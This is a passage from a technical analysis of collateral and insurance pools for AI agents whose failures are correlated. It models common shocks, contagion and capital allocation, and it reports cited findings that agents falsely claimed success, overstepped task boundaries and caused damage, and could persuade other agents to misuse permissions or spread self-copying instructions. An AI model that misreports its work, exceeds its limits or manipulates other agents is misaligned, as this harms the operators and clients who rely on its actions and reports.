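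Difficult questions also raise the correlation, since even unrelated models tend to fail on them. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by the open models' errors. The correlation between frontier models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the correlation. The small-model study found that wrong answer keys were not the main source of correlation either.

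Leaked answers are a problem mainly for questions about past events. If several models saw the outcome in training, they will all answer correctly, and their agreement is no evidence of how they would handle a new case. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks, but the mean correlation was almost the same without them, at 0.78.

Most wrong answers would never lead to claims against the pool. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models as agents on tasks with and without added hazards. Without hazards, the agents falsely reported success in 27% of runs but caused unintended damage in only 1.5%. When the task included a boundary that the agent could overstep, damage rose to 25%. This kind of change is a risk to a pool because one new hazard can raise the claim rate of many agents at once, even if their ordinary mistakes are unrelated.

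The failure rates also differ. The coding agents failed on 21% to 85% of the bugs, while the example agents cause a loss in 1% of years. A correlation measured among frequent failures may not hold for rare ones.

### What an average correlation leaves out

Even an accurate r would not determine how bad the worst year could be. Suppose two versions of the example pool have the same 1% failure rate, the same r of 0.01 and the same standard deviation of the average loss. In one, an event that happens about once in 10,000 years makes all 1,000 agents fail, which costs $100 million. In the other, an event that happens once a century makes about 109 of them fail, which costs $10.9 million.

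Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. Chen also tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. A standard credit-risk model, fitted to the pairwise results, predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2% (17 problems). The credit-risk model's predictions were accurate for pairs and became steadily worse for larger groups.

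The credit model also uses a different kind of correlation. It assumes a hidden score behind each outcome and takes as its input the correlation between those scores, which was 0.78. The correlation between the failures themselves was 0.53. Putting 0.53 into the model makes the actual rate of joint failure look 32 times the predicted rate, when the correct ratio is about 2.5. Anyone who uses a study's r in a loss model should check which of the two correlations the model takes.

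The type of task had a large effect on how often all the models failed. With multiple-choice science questions, Chen found no case among 130 in which every model was wrong. When the models had to answer in their own words, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions. Most agents do open-ended work, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often they all fail together.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) uses the term "conjunctive error" for the failure of every model on the same case, and explains how training data can cause it. If the data contain no example of some rare type of case, every model trained on them may get it wrong, and retraining with different random settings will not help. An operator could run years of ordinary tasks without meeting such a case.

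The average correlation can even fall when shared errors become more common. Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key of a test so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong together more often. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the majority had become less reliable. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates markets with AI advisers. Across 240 simulated economies, the correlation between the advisers' views explained only 12% of the variation in extreme losses, while an index based mainly on what the advisers bought and sold explained 56%. For a pool, the closest equivalent to that index would be a record of what members' agents did and lost.

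### Claims, incidents and outages

Claims records would be the best evidence, because they record losses rather than mistakes. A useful record would include the date and size of each claim, the versions of the model and packages in use, and the cause, once known. Incident reports add near misses. If a malicious package reaches 80 members and three of them lose money, the pool can estimate how far such a package spreads and how often exposure leads to a claim.

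Outage logs are easier to obtain, since many providers publish when each problem began and ended. If three providers were each independently down 1% of the time, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. On 3 September 2026, three of them had problems at once for about half an hour. These logs can reveal that providers depend on shared equipment, but they don't record wrong actions by agents that are working normally.

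All these records are still sparse. Cover for agents is new, and an operator who refunds a customer privately, as Replit did, leaves no claim on record. Causes are hard to trace when a thief uses stolen keys weeks after a breach. Providers also replace their models so often that a five-year record would mostly describe retired ones.

Even perfect data on past failures might cover too few years to show how strongly they are correlated. If a severe shared event has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years of data will contain none. Ten years without one are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance as high as 26%. A lack of shared failures in a new pool's first years therefore doesn't prove that its members fail independently.

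### From a point estimate to a range

Until better records exist, a pool can build a range for r from two quantities that are easier to discuss than a correlation. Let w be the share of claims that come from shared events, and f the share of all members that such an event hits. When failures are rare:

r ≈ w × f

If one member has failed, the probability that a shared event caused the failure is w. If a shared event was the cause, each other member has also failed with probability f. If events differ in size, f should be an average that gives more weight to events with more claims.

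For a middle estimate, w can be 16.8%, the share of cyber losses that Biener and colleagues found were related to a loss at another firm. f can be 2.7%, from the earlier example of a model defect that hit about 27 of the 1,000 members. The high case assumes that half of all claims come from shared events and that each event hits a fifth of the pool, which is about three quarters of the members using the largest model provider. The low case assumes small, fairly unimportant shared events.

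| Case | w | f | r | Effective number (of 1,000) | Standard deviation of the average loss | Shared event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0% | – | 0 | 1,000 | $315 | None |
| Low | 5% | 1% | 0.0005 | 667 | $385 | 10 claims, every 20 years |
| Middle | 16.8% | 2.7% | 0.0045 | 182 | $738 | 27 claims, every 16 years |
| High | 50% | 20% | 0.1 | 10 | $3,161 | 200 claims, every 40 years |

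The correlations in the low and high cases differ by a factor of 200, and the standard deviations by a factor of about eight. The middle case takes its w from ordinary cyber losses and its f from an invented event, so it is not strictly a best estimate. All three values of r are well below the 0.4 to 0.9 that is typical when models answer the same questions. Using values in that range for r would make almost any pool look worthless.

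Any later calculation that uses r should also use the last column, since the same r can come from frequent small events or rare large ones. The estimate of f is easier to improve than the estimate of w. A pool can use its inventory to count how many members depend on each model, cloud region or package, and that count limits how many claims one fault can cause directly. To estimate w, the pool needs to know what caused actual claims, so it should record the cause of every claim from the first one.

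## Calculating a pool's losses when its agents share a cause of failure

Suppose all 1,000 agents in the example pool run on one foundation model, and about once a century a defect in that model makes 40% of them fail in the same year. Each agent still has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100,000 loss, so the expected loss is still $1,000 per agent. But the expected shortfall for the worst 1% of years rises from about $1,900 per agent to about $40,400, and it remains at about that level even if 9,000 more agents on the same model join.

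### The single-model pool

The defect is a common shock, a single event that raises the failure chance of many agents at once. A 1% chance of a shock that hits 40% of members adds 0.4 percentage points to each agent's failure chance. That leaves about 0.6 points for independent failures.

In a year without a shock, about six agents fail and the pool pays $600,000. In a shock year, the defect makes about 400 agents fail, and three or four of the other 600 fail for unrelated reasons, so the pool owes about $40.4 million. Because the shock has a 1% chance, the shock years are exactly the worst 1% of years, and the average loss in those years is the expected shortfall. A fund of $1.93 million, which would be enough if agents failed independently, would cover less than 5% of that loss.

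| | Independent agents | Single-model pool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Failures in a year without a shock | 10 | 6 |
| Failure correlation | 0 | 0.16 |
| Effective number of agents (of 1,000) | 1,000 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of the average loss, 1,000 agents | $315 | $3,966 |
| Expected shortfall per agent, 1,000 agents | $1,928 | $40,361 |
| Expected shortfall per agent, 10,000 agents | $1,275 | $40,361 |

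Two given agents now both fail in about 0.166% of years, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent, which gives the correlation of 0.16. The earlier approximation r ≈ w × f gives the same answer, since the shock causes 40% of all claims and hits 40% of the members.

In 99 years out of 100, this pool does better than the independent one. After ten years without a shock, the pool's managers would see a failure rate of about 0.6% and might well cut the premium from $1,000 to $600.

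The 40% figure is invented and harsh. It is twice the reach of the shared event in the previous section's high case, and far more than the share of Windows machines that the CrowdStrike update disabled.

### Where the floor comes from

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a floor of this kind exists for any fleet with a common shock. They write the loss of agent k as:

L_k = a_k × J + ξ_k

J is the shock, which equals M with probability c and zero otherwise. The loading a_k measures agent k's exposure to the shock. The loadings average 1, so M is the average loss per agent from the shock when it occurs. ξ_k is the agent's own loss. The theorem assumes that these own losses are independent of each other and of the shock, and share a distribution with mean μ and finite variance. It also assumes that c is at most α, the share of years treated as the pool's worst.

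The proof has four steps:

1. Average the losses over all N agents. The result is the shock times the average loading, plus the average of the agents' own losses.
2. Let N grow. By the law of large numbers, the average of the own losses approaches μ, and the average loading approaches 1. The average loss therefore approaches J + μ, which has only two possible values: μ in ordinary years and M + μ in shock years.
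3. Expected shortfall follows it to that limit. If two losses differ by ε on average, their expected shortfalls differ by at most ε/α, so the difference disappears as ε goes to zero.
4. Calculate the expected shortfall of J + μ. The worst α of years contains every shock year, so J contributes Mc/α, and μ is a constant.

The result is:

ES_α(A) → Mc/α + μ

The expected loss is Mc + μ, so the non-diversifiable floor exceeds it by Mc(1 − α)/α. This gap does not depend on N, and it is zero only if the shock can never happen or causes no loss.

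In the example, M is $40,000, c and α are both 1%, and μ is about $600, which gives $40,600. This is slightly more than the $40,361 in the table because the formula counts two losses for an agent that the shock hits and that also fails on its own, while each agent in the example can lose $100,000 only once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this double counting by drawing all losses in a shock year from a separate distribution. The variance of the average loss then approaches c(1 − c) times the squared difference between the mean losses in years with and without a shock. Those means are $40,361 and $602 here, so the standard deviation can never fall below $3,956. With 1,000 members, the pool is already within $10 of that minimum.

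The formula holds only when c is at most α. If the same shock came once in 200 years, it would meet this condition but fill only half of the worst 1%. The floor in a very large pool would drop to about $20,600, although a shock year would cost just as much as before. If the shock came once in 50 years, c would exceed α, and the formula would give Mc/α = $80,000, twice what any shock costs. The correct figure in that case is M + μ.

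Nagaraj and Lee checked the theorem by simulating fleets of up to 2,048 agents and found an expected shortfall of 0.752 (in units of the shock's size), compared with 0.750 from the formula. The close match confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents. Nagaraj and Lee call all their parameters illustrative and describe calibration as largely unsolved, because a fleet's whole history may contain one fleet-wide event or none.

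A range is therefore safer than a single figure. The cases from the previous section, with the frequency and size of their shared events, give the following results for 1,000 agents, if each event strikes members at random:

| Case | Shared event | Failure correlation | Expected shortfall per agent, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 0 | $1,900 |
| Low | 10 claims, every 20 years | 0.0005 | $2,600 |
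| Middle | 27 claims, every 16 years | 0.0045 | $4,400 |
| High | 200 claims, every 40 years | 0.1 | $21,600 |
| Single model | 400 claims, every 100 years | 0.16 | $40,400 |

Even in the middle case, the pool needs less than a twentieth of the $100,000 that a lone agent would have to lock up. Adding members would lower the figure slightly, but never below about $3,500. In the high case and the single-model case, pooling still reduces the collateral required, but by a factor of two to five instead of fifty.

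### The common-cause fraction

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment, because a second pump is of little use if whatever stops the first one stops it too. Their simplest tool is the common-cause fraction, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause disabling the whole group. If each component fails with probability p, the whole group fails together with probability βp, and each component fails alone with probability about (1 − β)p.

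With β at 0.4, the example pool has a 0.4% chance per year of losing all 1,000 agents at once, a $100 million loss about once every 250 years. In a large pool, the expected shortfall for the worst 1% of years is again about $40,400 per agent, because all the agents fail together in 40% of those years. The failure correlation, however, is 0.40 instead of 0.16. A fund of $40.4 million would cover the earlier shock in full, but only two fifths of the $100 million loss.

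Real shared causes often disable only part of a group. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe how US nuclear plants deal with this. For a group of m components, the alpha factor α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of recorded events with k failures. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 1.07%. It is higher for three of the five groups of causes in the US records: 1.5% for design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or debris. A pool that records the cause of each claim could calculate α₂ for each cause in the same way.

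The pump figures themselves would be a poor guide to agents, because agents can fail together in ways that pumps do not. An attacker can compromise many agents by taking over one software maintainer's account, and agents can install the same update within a minute of each other. The method also needs a lot of data. The US database contains 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues name this decline as one of the biggest obstacles to future estimates. A pool of 1,000 agents would need an alpha factor for every possible number of failures, so the method is practical only for small groups.

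Ma and colleagues also make an exception for digital control systems, where one fault can affect several components. They recommend modeling such a dependency explicitly in the plant's model instead of covering it with a general fraction. The same advice seems right for a pool that already knows which members use LiteLLM.

### The one-factor threshold model

Banks use another approach for loans, which Oldrich Vasicek developed in the 1980s. It gives each borrower, or here each agent, a hidden score:

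z_i = √θ × F + √(1 − θ) × ε_i

F is a factor that all agents share, such as how hostile the year is, and ε_i is agent i's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The agent fails if its score falls below the threshold Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so its overall chance of failure is p. The correlation between two agents' scores is θ.

Once F is known, the agents' failures are independent, and in a large pool the share that fails is almost exactly the failure chance for that F. A bad year is therefore a year with a low F. The share of members that fail in a year at the edge of the worst α is:

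x = Φ[ (Φ⁻¹(p) + √θ × Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(1 − θ) ]

The Basel rules for bank capital use this formula. *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution* (van der Burgt, 2026) gives the Basel value of θ for a loan with a 1% default chance as 0.193. For the worst 1% of years, the numerator is −2.326 + 0.439 × 2.326 = −1.304. Dividing by √0.807, or 0.898, gives −1.452, and Φ of that is 7.3%. An agent pool with the same θ would have about 73 failures at the threshold of its worst 1% of years, or a loss of $7,300 per agent. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss over that worst 1% of years, is about $10,200 per agent.

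The formula assumes an infinite pool, but this hardly matters for 1,000 members. In simulations of portfolios with 2 to 2,000 loans, van der Burgt found that a correction for size is relevant only below about 100 loans.

The hidden scores are more strongly correlated than the failures, as in Chen's test of language models, and the gap is large when failures are rare. With θ at 0.193, the probability that two loans both default is 0.0326%, which gives a failure correlation of only 0.023. To match the single-model pool's failure correlation of 0.16, θ must be about 0.57, which makes the expected shortfall about $32,000 per agent. A designer who mistakenly entered 0.16 as θ would calculate a shortfall of about $8,600 per agent.

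A single factor cannot represent a pool in which some agents share one thing and others share another. Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, apply the threshold model to blockchain stakes and give each stake its own exposure to several factors, such as the operator, the software and the cloud provider. They derive the correlations from these exposures because pairwise correlations entered by hand can easily form a combination that no set of real events could produce. A pool of agents could take the exposures from its inventory.

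### The same correlation with different tails

The three approaches can match on the failure chance of every agent and the correlation of every pair, and still give different estimates of losses in bad years. The following table shows figures for a very large pool in which every agent has a 1% failure chance and every pair has a failure correlation of 0.16.

| Loss model | Shared event | Expected shortfall per agent, worst 1% | Expected shortfall per agent, worst 0.1% |
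|---|---|---|---|
| Common shock | 40% fail, once in 100 years | $40,400 | $40,400 |
| Threshold model, θ = 0.57 | Varies continuously | $32,000 | $62,000 |
| Common-cause fraction, β = 0.16 | All fail, once in about 630 years | $16,700 | $100,000 |

The cases rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. A designer who looks only at the worst 1% of years would rank the total failure as the mildest case, although it is the only one that costs every member $100,000. Calculating both columns before choosing a fund size would be sensible.

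Similar differences appear within the threshold model if the shared factor is not normally distributed. *Dependence measures as spectral risk measures* (2026) compares a normal version with one based on Student's t distribution, which makes extreme scores tend to occur together. Several standard measures of overall dependence are practically equal for the two versions. But if each loan has a 1% chance of default, the average loss in the worst 0.1% of outcomes is 18% of the portfolio under the normal version and 52% under the t version. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) also finds large differences for 1,000 loans with a 2% chance of default, and warns that the normal version typically understates how often extreme losses coincide.

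Data on pairs cannot settle the choice, so every credit model has to add what *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) calls "ad hoc and hard-to-justify assumptions". For a pool of agents, the best guide is probably the mechanism behind the failures:

- **Common shock:** This suits causes that the pool can name, such as a faulty model update or a malicious package. The inventory shows how many members each one could reach.
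- **Common-cause fraction:** This suits small groups of nearly identical agents, such as a main agent and its backup. In a large pool it makes every shared event total, which exaggerates the size of each event and makes it look too rare.
- **Threshold model:** This suits pressures that vary from year to year without any single event, such as the number of attacks. It can still be too mild in the tail. Chen's credit model, which was of this type, underestimated how often all the language models failed together.

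A pool can also combine explicit shocks for its main suppliers with a weak hidden factor for everything else. Nagaraj and Lee note that credit researchers had to do something similar because observable factors did not fully explain why defaults clustered. A hidden factor would also give a pool some protection against dependencies that its inventory has missed.

### Failures that spread

So far the shared cause has reached each agent directly. If agents can also pass a failure to each other, as with self-spreading instructions, the number of victims depends on the branching ratio, R. This is the average number of other agents to which one compromised agent passes the failure. If each agent deals with 20 others and the failure passes to each with a chance of 10%, R is 2. (Nagaraj and Lee write β for the branching ratio, which here stands for the common-cause fraction.)

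If R is below one, each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, so the chain dies out. A failure that starts with one agent then reaches about 1/(1 − R) agents in all, which is two if R is 0.5 and five if R is 0.8. If R is above one, the chain may still die out early, but if it doesn't, it reaches the same share of the pool whatever the pool's size.

That share, S, follows from asking how an agent escapes. In a large pool where contacts are random, the number of routes by which the failure could reach a given agent from compromised ones averages R × S, and the chance that there are none is e^(−RS). The share that escapes is 1 − S, so:

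S = 1 − e^(−RS)

For R = 2, substituting a guess of S = 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 1 − e^(−1.6) = 0.798. Substituting 0.798 gives 0.797, and repeating the step no longer changes the result to three decimal places. In the example pool, 797 agents would fail and the pool would owe $79.7 million.

| Branching ratio | Share reached in a large outbreak | Cost to a pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
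| 0.8 | Almost none | About $500,000 |
| 1.2 | 31% | $31 million |
| 1.6 | 64% | $64 million |
| 2.0 | 80% | $80 million |

In this random network, the chance that a failure in one agent starts a large outbreak is also S, so at R = 2 about a fifth of such failures die out early.

These values of R can apply only to rare failures that copy themselves. A wrong payment, for example, doesn't usually make another agent pay the wrong account. The pool has about ten ordinary failures a year, and if each could spread with an R of 2, a large outbreak would be almost certain every year, which would contradict the 1% chance of failure.

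Spread also makes a common shock worse, even when R is below one. If the shock first hits a share g of the pool, the final share is the solution of:

S = 1 − (1 − g) × e^(−RS)

When g is 40% and R is 0.5, the final share S is 54%. If only the shock spreads, the single-model pool's expected shortfall rises from $40,400 to about $54,500 per agent, and its expected loss to about $1,140. For small shocks, S is close to g/(1 − R), so an R of 0.5 nearly doubles the number of agents that fail after a shock that initially hits 27.

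An agent can pass a failure on by exploiting a technical link, such as a shared password, or by persuading another agent to use its own permissions to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee show that the branching ratios (R) of the two routes add together if an agent reached by either route then spreads the failure by both. A pool checked only for technical links might have an R of 0.8 and appear safe, but persuasion with an R of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.2, enough for an outbreak that reaches 31% of members. If persuaded agents can spread the failure only by persuasion, the ratios do not add together, and a large outbreak requires one of them to exceed 1 by itself.

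Some evidence suggests that persuasion would work. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models traded on signals labelled with colours. When the experimenters marked good news in red and bad news in green, about a quarter of all decisions became errors, although the stated probabilities were unchanged. Nobody was attacking the agents, so a message written to deceive them might cause more errors.

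The network is the weakest part of the calculation. Most pools would have a few very busy agents, such as a payment service that deals with nearly everyone, and these agents help a failure spread. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold too, but not necessarily at the value their formula gives.

### Agents that respond to each other

Agents can also amplify a loss without passing on a fault. If trading agents sell because other agents are selling, everyone's losses rise with the average. Nagaraj and Lee add this to the common-shock model by letting each agent take on a share λ of the other agents' average loss. When they average over all agents, the same average appears on both sides:

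A = (shock and own losses) + λA

Solving for A shows that the average loss grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). The expected loss, the expected shortfall and the gap between them grow by the same factor. If λ is 0.2, the factor is 1.25, and the single-model pool's expected shortfall rises from $40,400 to about $50,500 per agent. If λ is 0.5, the loss doubles.

Because the multiplier has no upper limit, the formula can give losses larger than are possible in the example. At λ = 0.6, it gives an expected shortfall of about $100,900 per agent, more than the pool would owe if every agent failed. The formula is a reasonable approximation only while most agents are still unharmed.

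Without a shock, a constant λ raises the average loss but creates no floor, because the agents' own losses average out before λ multiplies them. If agents rely on each other more in bad years, however, that can create a shared risk even among agents on different models, so a pool that mixes models to diversify may still be exposed.

The experiment by Hansen and Lee suggests that λ is low by default. Language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals in the original experiment. The models copied the crowd more when the experimenters told them to maximise profit and copying was profitable. An operator's instructions can therefore change λ, so a pool could ask to see those instructions.

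A pool should not count the same amplification twice. A shock size estimated from past claims needs no multiplier, because those claims already include any spread or response that took place. A shock size estimated from an inventory needs one, because it counts only the agents that the fault hits directly. A pool also cannot tell from total claims which mechanism was at work. Nagaraj and Lee explain that a hidden shared factor, contagion and mutual response all look alike in totals, and that telling them apart would require deliberately changing which agents can contact each other.

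### Simulating an actual pool

A real pool has many shared components and members of different sizes, so no single formula covers it. A simulation of one year can follow these steps:

1. For each shared component in the inventory, draw at random whether it fails that year and which of its users fail as a result.
2. Draw each member's own failures, using a chance low enough that its total failure rate, including shocks, stays at the estimated 1%.
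3. Let failures that can copy themselves spread along the members' actual contacts.
4. Cap each member's loss and add up the total.

The expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1,000 of 100,000 simulated years. For the single-model pool, such a run would typically include between about 970 and 1,030 shock years, so chance would change the result by no more than a few percent.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. If the designer adds the shock to an unchanged 1% chance of independent failure, the expected loss rises to about $1,400 per agent, and the pool will overcharge its members in ordinary years.

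Differences in members' size matter less when their failures are correlated. The variance formula of Zhang and colleagues replaces the number of members with a concentration index, H, the sum of the members' squared shares of the total cover. If 100 of the 1,000 members hold half of the cover, H rises from 0.001 to about 0.0028. This nearly triples the variance of the pool's loss if agents fail independently. With a failure correlation of 0.16, it adds only about 1%, because most of the variance already comes from the shared shock.

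## Setting the collateral and dividing it among the agents

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 agents run on one popular foundation model and the other 100 run on a second model. Each model has an independent 1% chance each year of a defect that makes 40% of the agents using it fail. Every agent still has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss. To cover the average loss in its worst 1% of years, the pool needs $36.4 million. Under a standard rule for dividing capital, each agent on the popular model would provide about $40,400 of that, and each agent on the second model would provide only $1,000.

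### From losses to a requirement

A designer who has simulated the pool's losses can turn them into stakes in five steps:

1. Choose how bad a period the pool must survive, and how long that period is.
2. Calculate the average loss in periods that bad.
3. Decide how much of each loss the agent's own bond will pay, and leave the rest to a shared layer.
4. Divide the shared layer among the agents.
5. Add a margin for uncertainty about how many agents one fault can reach.

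Changing the period can weaken the standard by accident. If the designer applies "the worst 1%" to months instead of years, the collateral covers only the kind of month that comes about once in eight years. The requirement falls to about $3.6 million, even though a defect would cost as much as before. The monthly equivalent of the yearly standard is the worst 0.083% of months. The period should also be at least as long as the pool would need to refill an empty fund.

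In a year when the popular model has its defect, about 363 of the agents that use it fail, along with one that uses the second model, and the pool owes $36.4 million. Such a year has a 1% chance of occurring, so these years make up the worst 1%. If the second model has its defect instead, about 46 agents fail, including those that fail for unrelated reasons, and the pool owes $4.6 million.

Because $36.4 million is an average, a fund of that size would fall short in about half the years when the popular model fails, though usually by less than $2 million. A fund of $40 million would be enough in nearly all of those years. The money must also be available to this pool alone, since stake that members have pledged elsewhere may already be gone.

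### A bond for each agent and a shared layer

With a first-loss bond, an agent's own money pays the first part of any loss it causes, and the shared layer pays the rest. Let b be the bond, N the number of agents, K the number that fail in the bad year and ℓ the loss per failure. The total that members must lock up is:

Total = N × b + K × (ℓ − b)

A larger bond raises the total, because the bonds of the 636 agents that don't fail pay for nothing.

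| Bond per agent | All bonds | Shared layer | Total locked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $36.4 million | $36.4 million |
| $5,000 | $5.0 million | $34.6 million | $39.6 million |
| $20,000 | $20.0 million | $29.1 million | $49.1 million |
| $100,000 | $100.0 million | $0 | $100.0 million |

Clearing houses face the same choice. A clearing house stands between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts and pays if one of them defaults. Each member posts initial margin, which covers only its own default, and contributes to a shared default fund. *Central Counterparty Default Waterfalls and Systemic Loss* shows in a theoretical model that a dollar in the shared fund stabilizes the clearing house more than a dollar of initial margin does, and lowers losses across the system.

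Operators are required to post a bond because they may take less care when others pay for their failures. Research on clearing houses gives mixed support for this reasoning. Capponi, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Designing Clearinghouse Default Funds*, concluded that a fund sized for the default of two members encourages all members to take too much risk. In a later model, Wang, Capponi and Zhang, in *A Theory of Collateral Requirements for Central Counterparties*, found that the shared fund encourages prudence more than initial margin does, dollar for dollar. A larger fund makes surviving more attractive because it reduces the bill that surviving members would face at the worst time. This result assumes that members' investments fail independently, and agents that share a foundation model do not meet this condition.

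A small bond seems a reasonable compromise. A $5,000 bond costs an operator five years' worth of expected losses each time its agent fails, but increases the total locked up by only 9%.

### Dividing the shared layer

Capital allocation, as banks and insurers practise it, often follows the Euler principle, which charges each member for the amount by which a small increase in its business raises the requirement of the whole. For expected shortfall, *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) shows that the charge is simply the member's average loss in the years that are worst for the whole portfolio:

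C_i = E[L_i | the pool is in its worst 1% of years]

L_i is the part of agent i's loss that falls on the shared layer. The individual losses sum to the pool's loss every year, so the charges sum to the whole shared layer.

In the pool's worst years, a user of the popular model has a 40.4% chance of failing. With a $5,000 bond, each failure costs the shared layer $95,000, so its charge is $38,300. A user of the second model has only its normal 1% chance of failing in those years, so its charge is $950.

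*Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) recommends using the same risk measure to set the total and to divide it. It warns that a division based on value at risk is not monotone, so an agent can pay less than another whose losses are never larger. The formula for expected shortfall normally requires losses that vary smoothly, which yes-or-no failures don't, but *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that contributions can still be defined in such cases. In a simulation of 100,000 years, the designer averages each agent's losses over the worst 1,000. A single user of the second model would fail in only about 10 of those years, give or take three, so it is better to average over all users of the same model.

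An agent's charge depends on the pool's bad years rather than its own. Xu and colleagues propose a premium that includes a loading for the average loss in the customer's own worst 5% of outcomes. That average is $20,000 for every agent here, whichever model it uses, so the loading cannot reflect crowding. They add that shared failures after a model update need a separate systemic layer.

The last step is to add a margin, because the designer doesn't know that a defect would reach 40% of users. If it reached 50%, with each agent's overall chance of failure still at 1%, the requirement would rise by $8.5 million. Assuming defects more frequent than once a century would add almost nothing, because defects in the popular model already account for the worst 1% of years. The designer should therefore be cautious about the reach. Nagaraj and Lee also tested several adverse changes at once in a simulation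 of a single agent's controls. Moderately worsening all the parameters together exceeded every risk limit, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3, while no large change to a single parameter exceeded them all.

| | Each user of the popular model (900) | Each user of the second model (100) | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-loss bond | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5.0 million |
| Shared layer | $38,300 | $950 | $34.6 million |
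| Margin for a 50% reach | $9,400 | $0 | $8.5 million |
| Total stake | $52,700 | $5,950 | $48.1 million |

The surcharge for the crowded model is about $46,800 per agent, but users of that model pay only about $4,700 more than they would under an equal split of $48,100 each. The rule therefore works mostly as a large discount for the minority who use other models.

That discount looks too generous. The 100 users of the second model would put a total of $95,000 into the shared layer, but a defect in their model would take out about $4.3 million. The result also depends heavily on the chosen standard. If the standard were based on the pool's worst 2% of years instead of its worst 1%, defects in either model would count. Every agent would then owe about $19,500 to the shared layer and there would be no surcharge, but the fund would be far too small to cover a defect in the popular model.

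A more stable method keeps the fund large enough for the worst 1% of years and charges for each part of it according to who would use it. A defect in either model would use the first $4.3 million, and the two models are equally likely to have one, so each group of users pays half of that. Only a defect in the popular model would use the rest, so that model's users pay for all of it. Before the margin, the shared-layer charge becomes about $36,000 for a user of the popular model and $21,700 for a user of the second. This still gives users a reason to choose the less crowded model without making it almost free.

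### The default funds of clearing houses

EU law has a simpler rule for sizing a shared fund. According to ESMA's *Article 42 Default fund*, a clearing house's default fund must be able to withstand, under "extreme but plausible market conditions", the default of the member to which it has the largest exposure, or of the second and third largest if their combined exposure is greater. The accompanying technical standard, *Review of Models, Stress Testing and Back Testing*, requires the clearing house's combined resources to cover the default of at least the two members to which it has the largest exposures.

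A rule based on the two largest members would be useless if applied to individual agents, because any two agents can cost the pool at most $200,000, and it loses $600,000 in an ordinary year. However, clearing houses treat related companies as a single member. Eurex's *Stress testing* explains that the German clearing house counts each member and its affiliates as one group.

We can infer from these rules, though they don't state it, that an agent pool should count all agents on the same model family as one member. Agents that share a model can fail together, just as affiliates that share finances can. In the example, covering the largest family would take about $36 million, and covering both would take about $40 million. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a parent company controls its affiliates, while the operators in a model family may never have heard of each other.

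Covering the shortfalls of two members may not be enough, even for a clearing house. Wang and colleagues conclude that a clearing house with many members should cover the shortfalls of a certain fraction of them. An agent pool that plans for a defect reaching 40% of a model's users already does this.

Clearing houses offer less guidance on how to divide the fund. Article 42 requires contributions in proportion to each member's exposure, and *Central Clearing Valuation Adjustment* (2015) gives initial margin as one measure that clearing houses use. Every agent in the example can cause the same loss, so a measure like this would charge users of either model the same amount.

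Menkveld (2017), in *Crowded Positions*, criticises clearing houses for overlooking a similar problem, in which many traders hold the same positions. In data from one clearing house, crowding increased the clearing house's exposure most on turbulent days, by about a third. Menkveld's proposal to charge the traders who cause the crowding, under the polluter-pays principle, is the closest precedent for a crowded-model surcharge.

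### Charging operators for a vendor's fault

An operator's choice of vendor affects how much collateral the pool needs. If one agent moves from the popular model to the second, the pool's requirement falls by roughly $39,000. Without a surcharge, the other members would bear the cost of an operator's decision to use the popular model. The surcharge doesn't imply that the operator is to blame when its vendor ships a defect, because the stake is not a fine.

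In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms whose agents can infect each other spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to others. The shortfall grows with the number of agents a failure could reach. A stake that rises with that number would give operators a reason to spend more.

The objection is stronger when operators have little choice. Three providers supply most deployments, and a client may insist on a particular model. An operator may also have picked a model before it became widely used. The pool can reduce this problem by fixing charges for the membership year and announcing new ones well before renewal.

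A surcharge can also push operators toward worse models. At a capital cost of 10% a year, the $46,800 difference is worth about $4,700 annually. An operator could save money by moving to the second model even if its agent failed in 4% of years instead of 1%. The pool would save too, but the agent's clients would have four times as many losses. The discount is also justified only if the two models fail separately. Ross and colleagues concluded from their trading experiments that using more models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures.

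### The cost of locked capital

When all 1,000 agents ran on one model, each had to lock up about $40,400. At 10% a year, locking up that much cost $4,040, about four times the expected loss of $1,000. If the agents had been independent, the cost would have been about $190.

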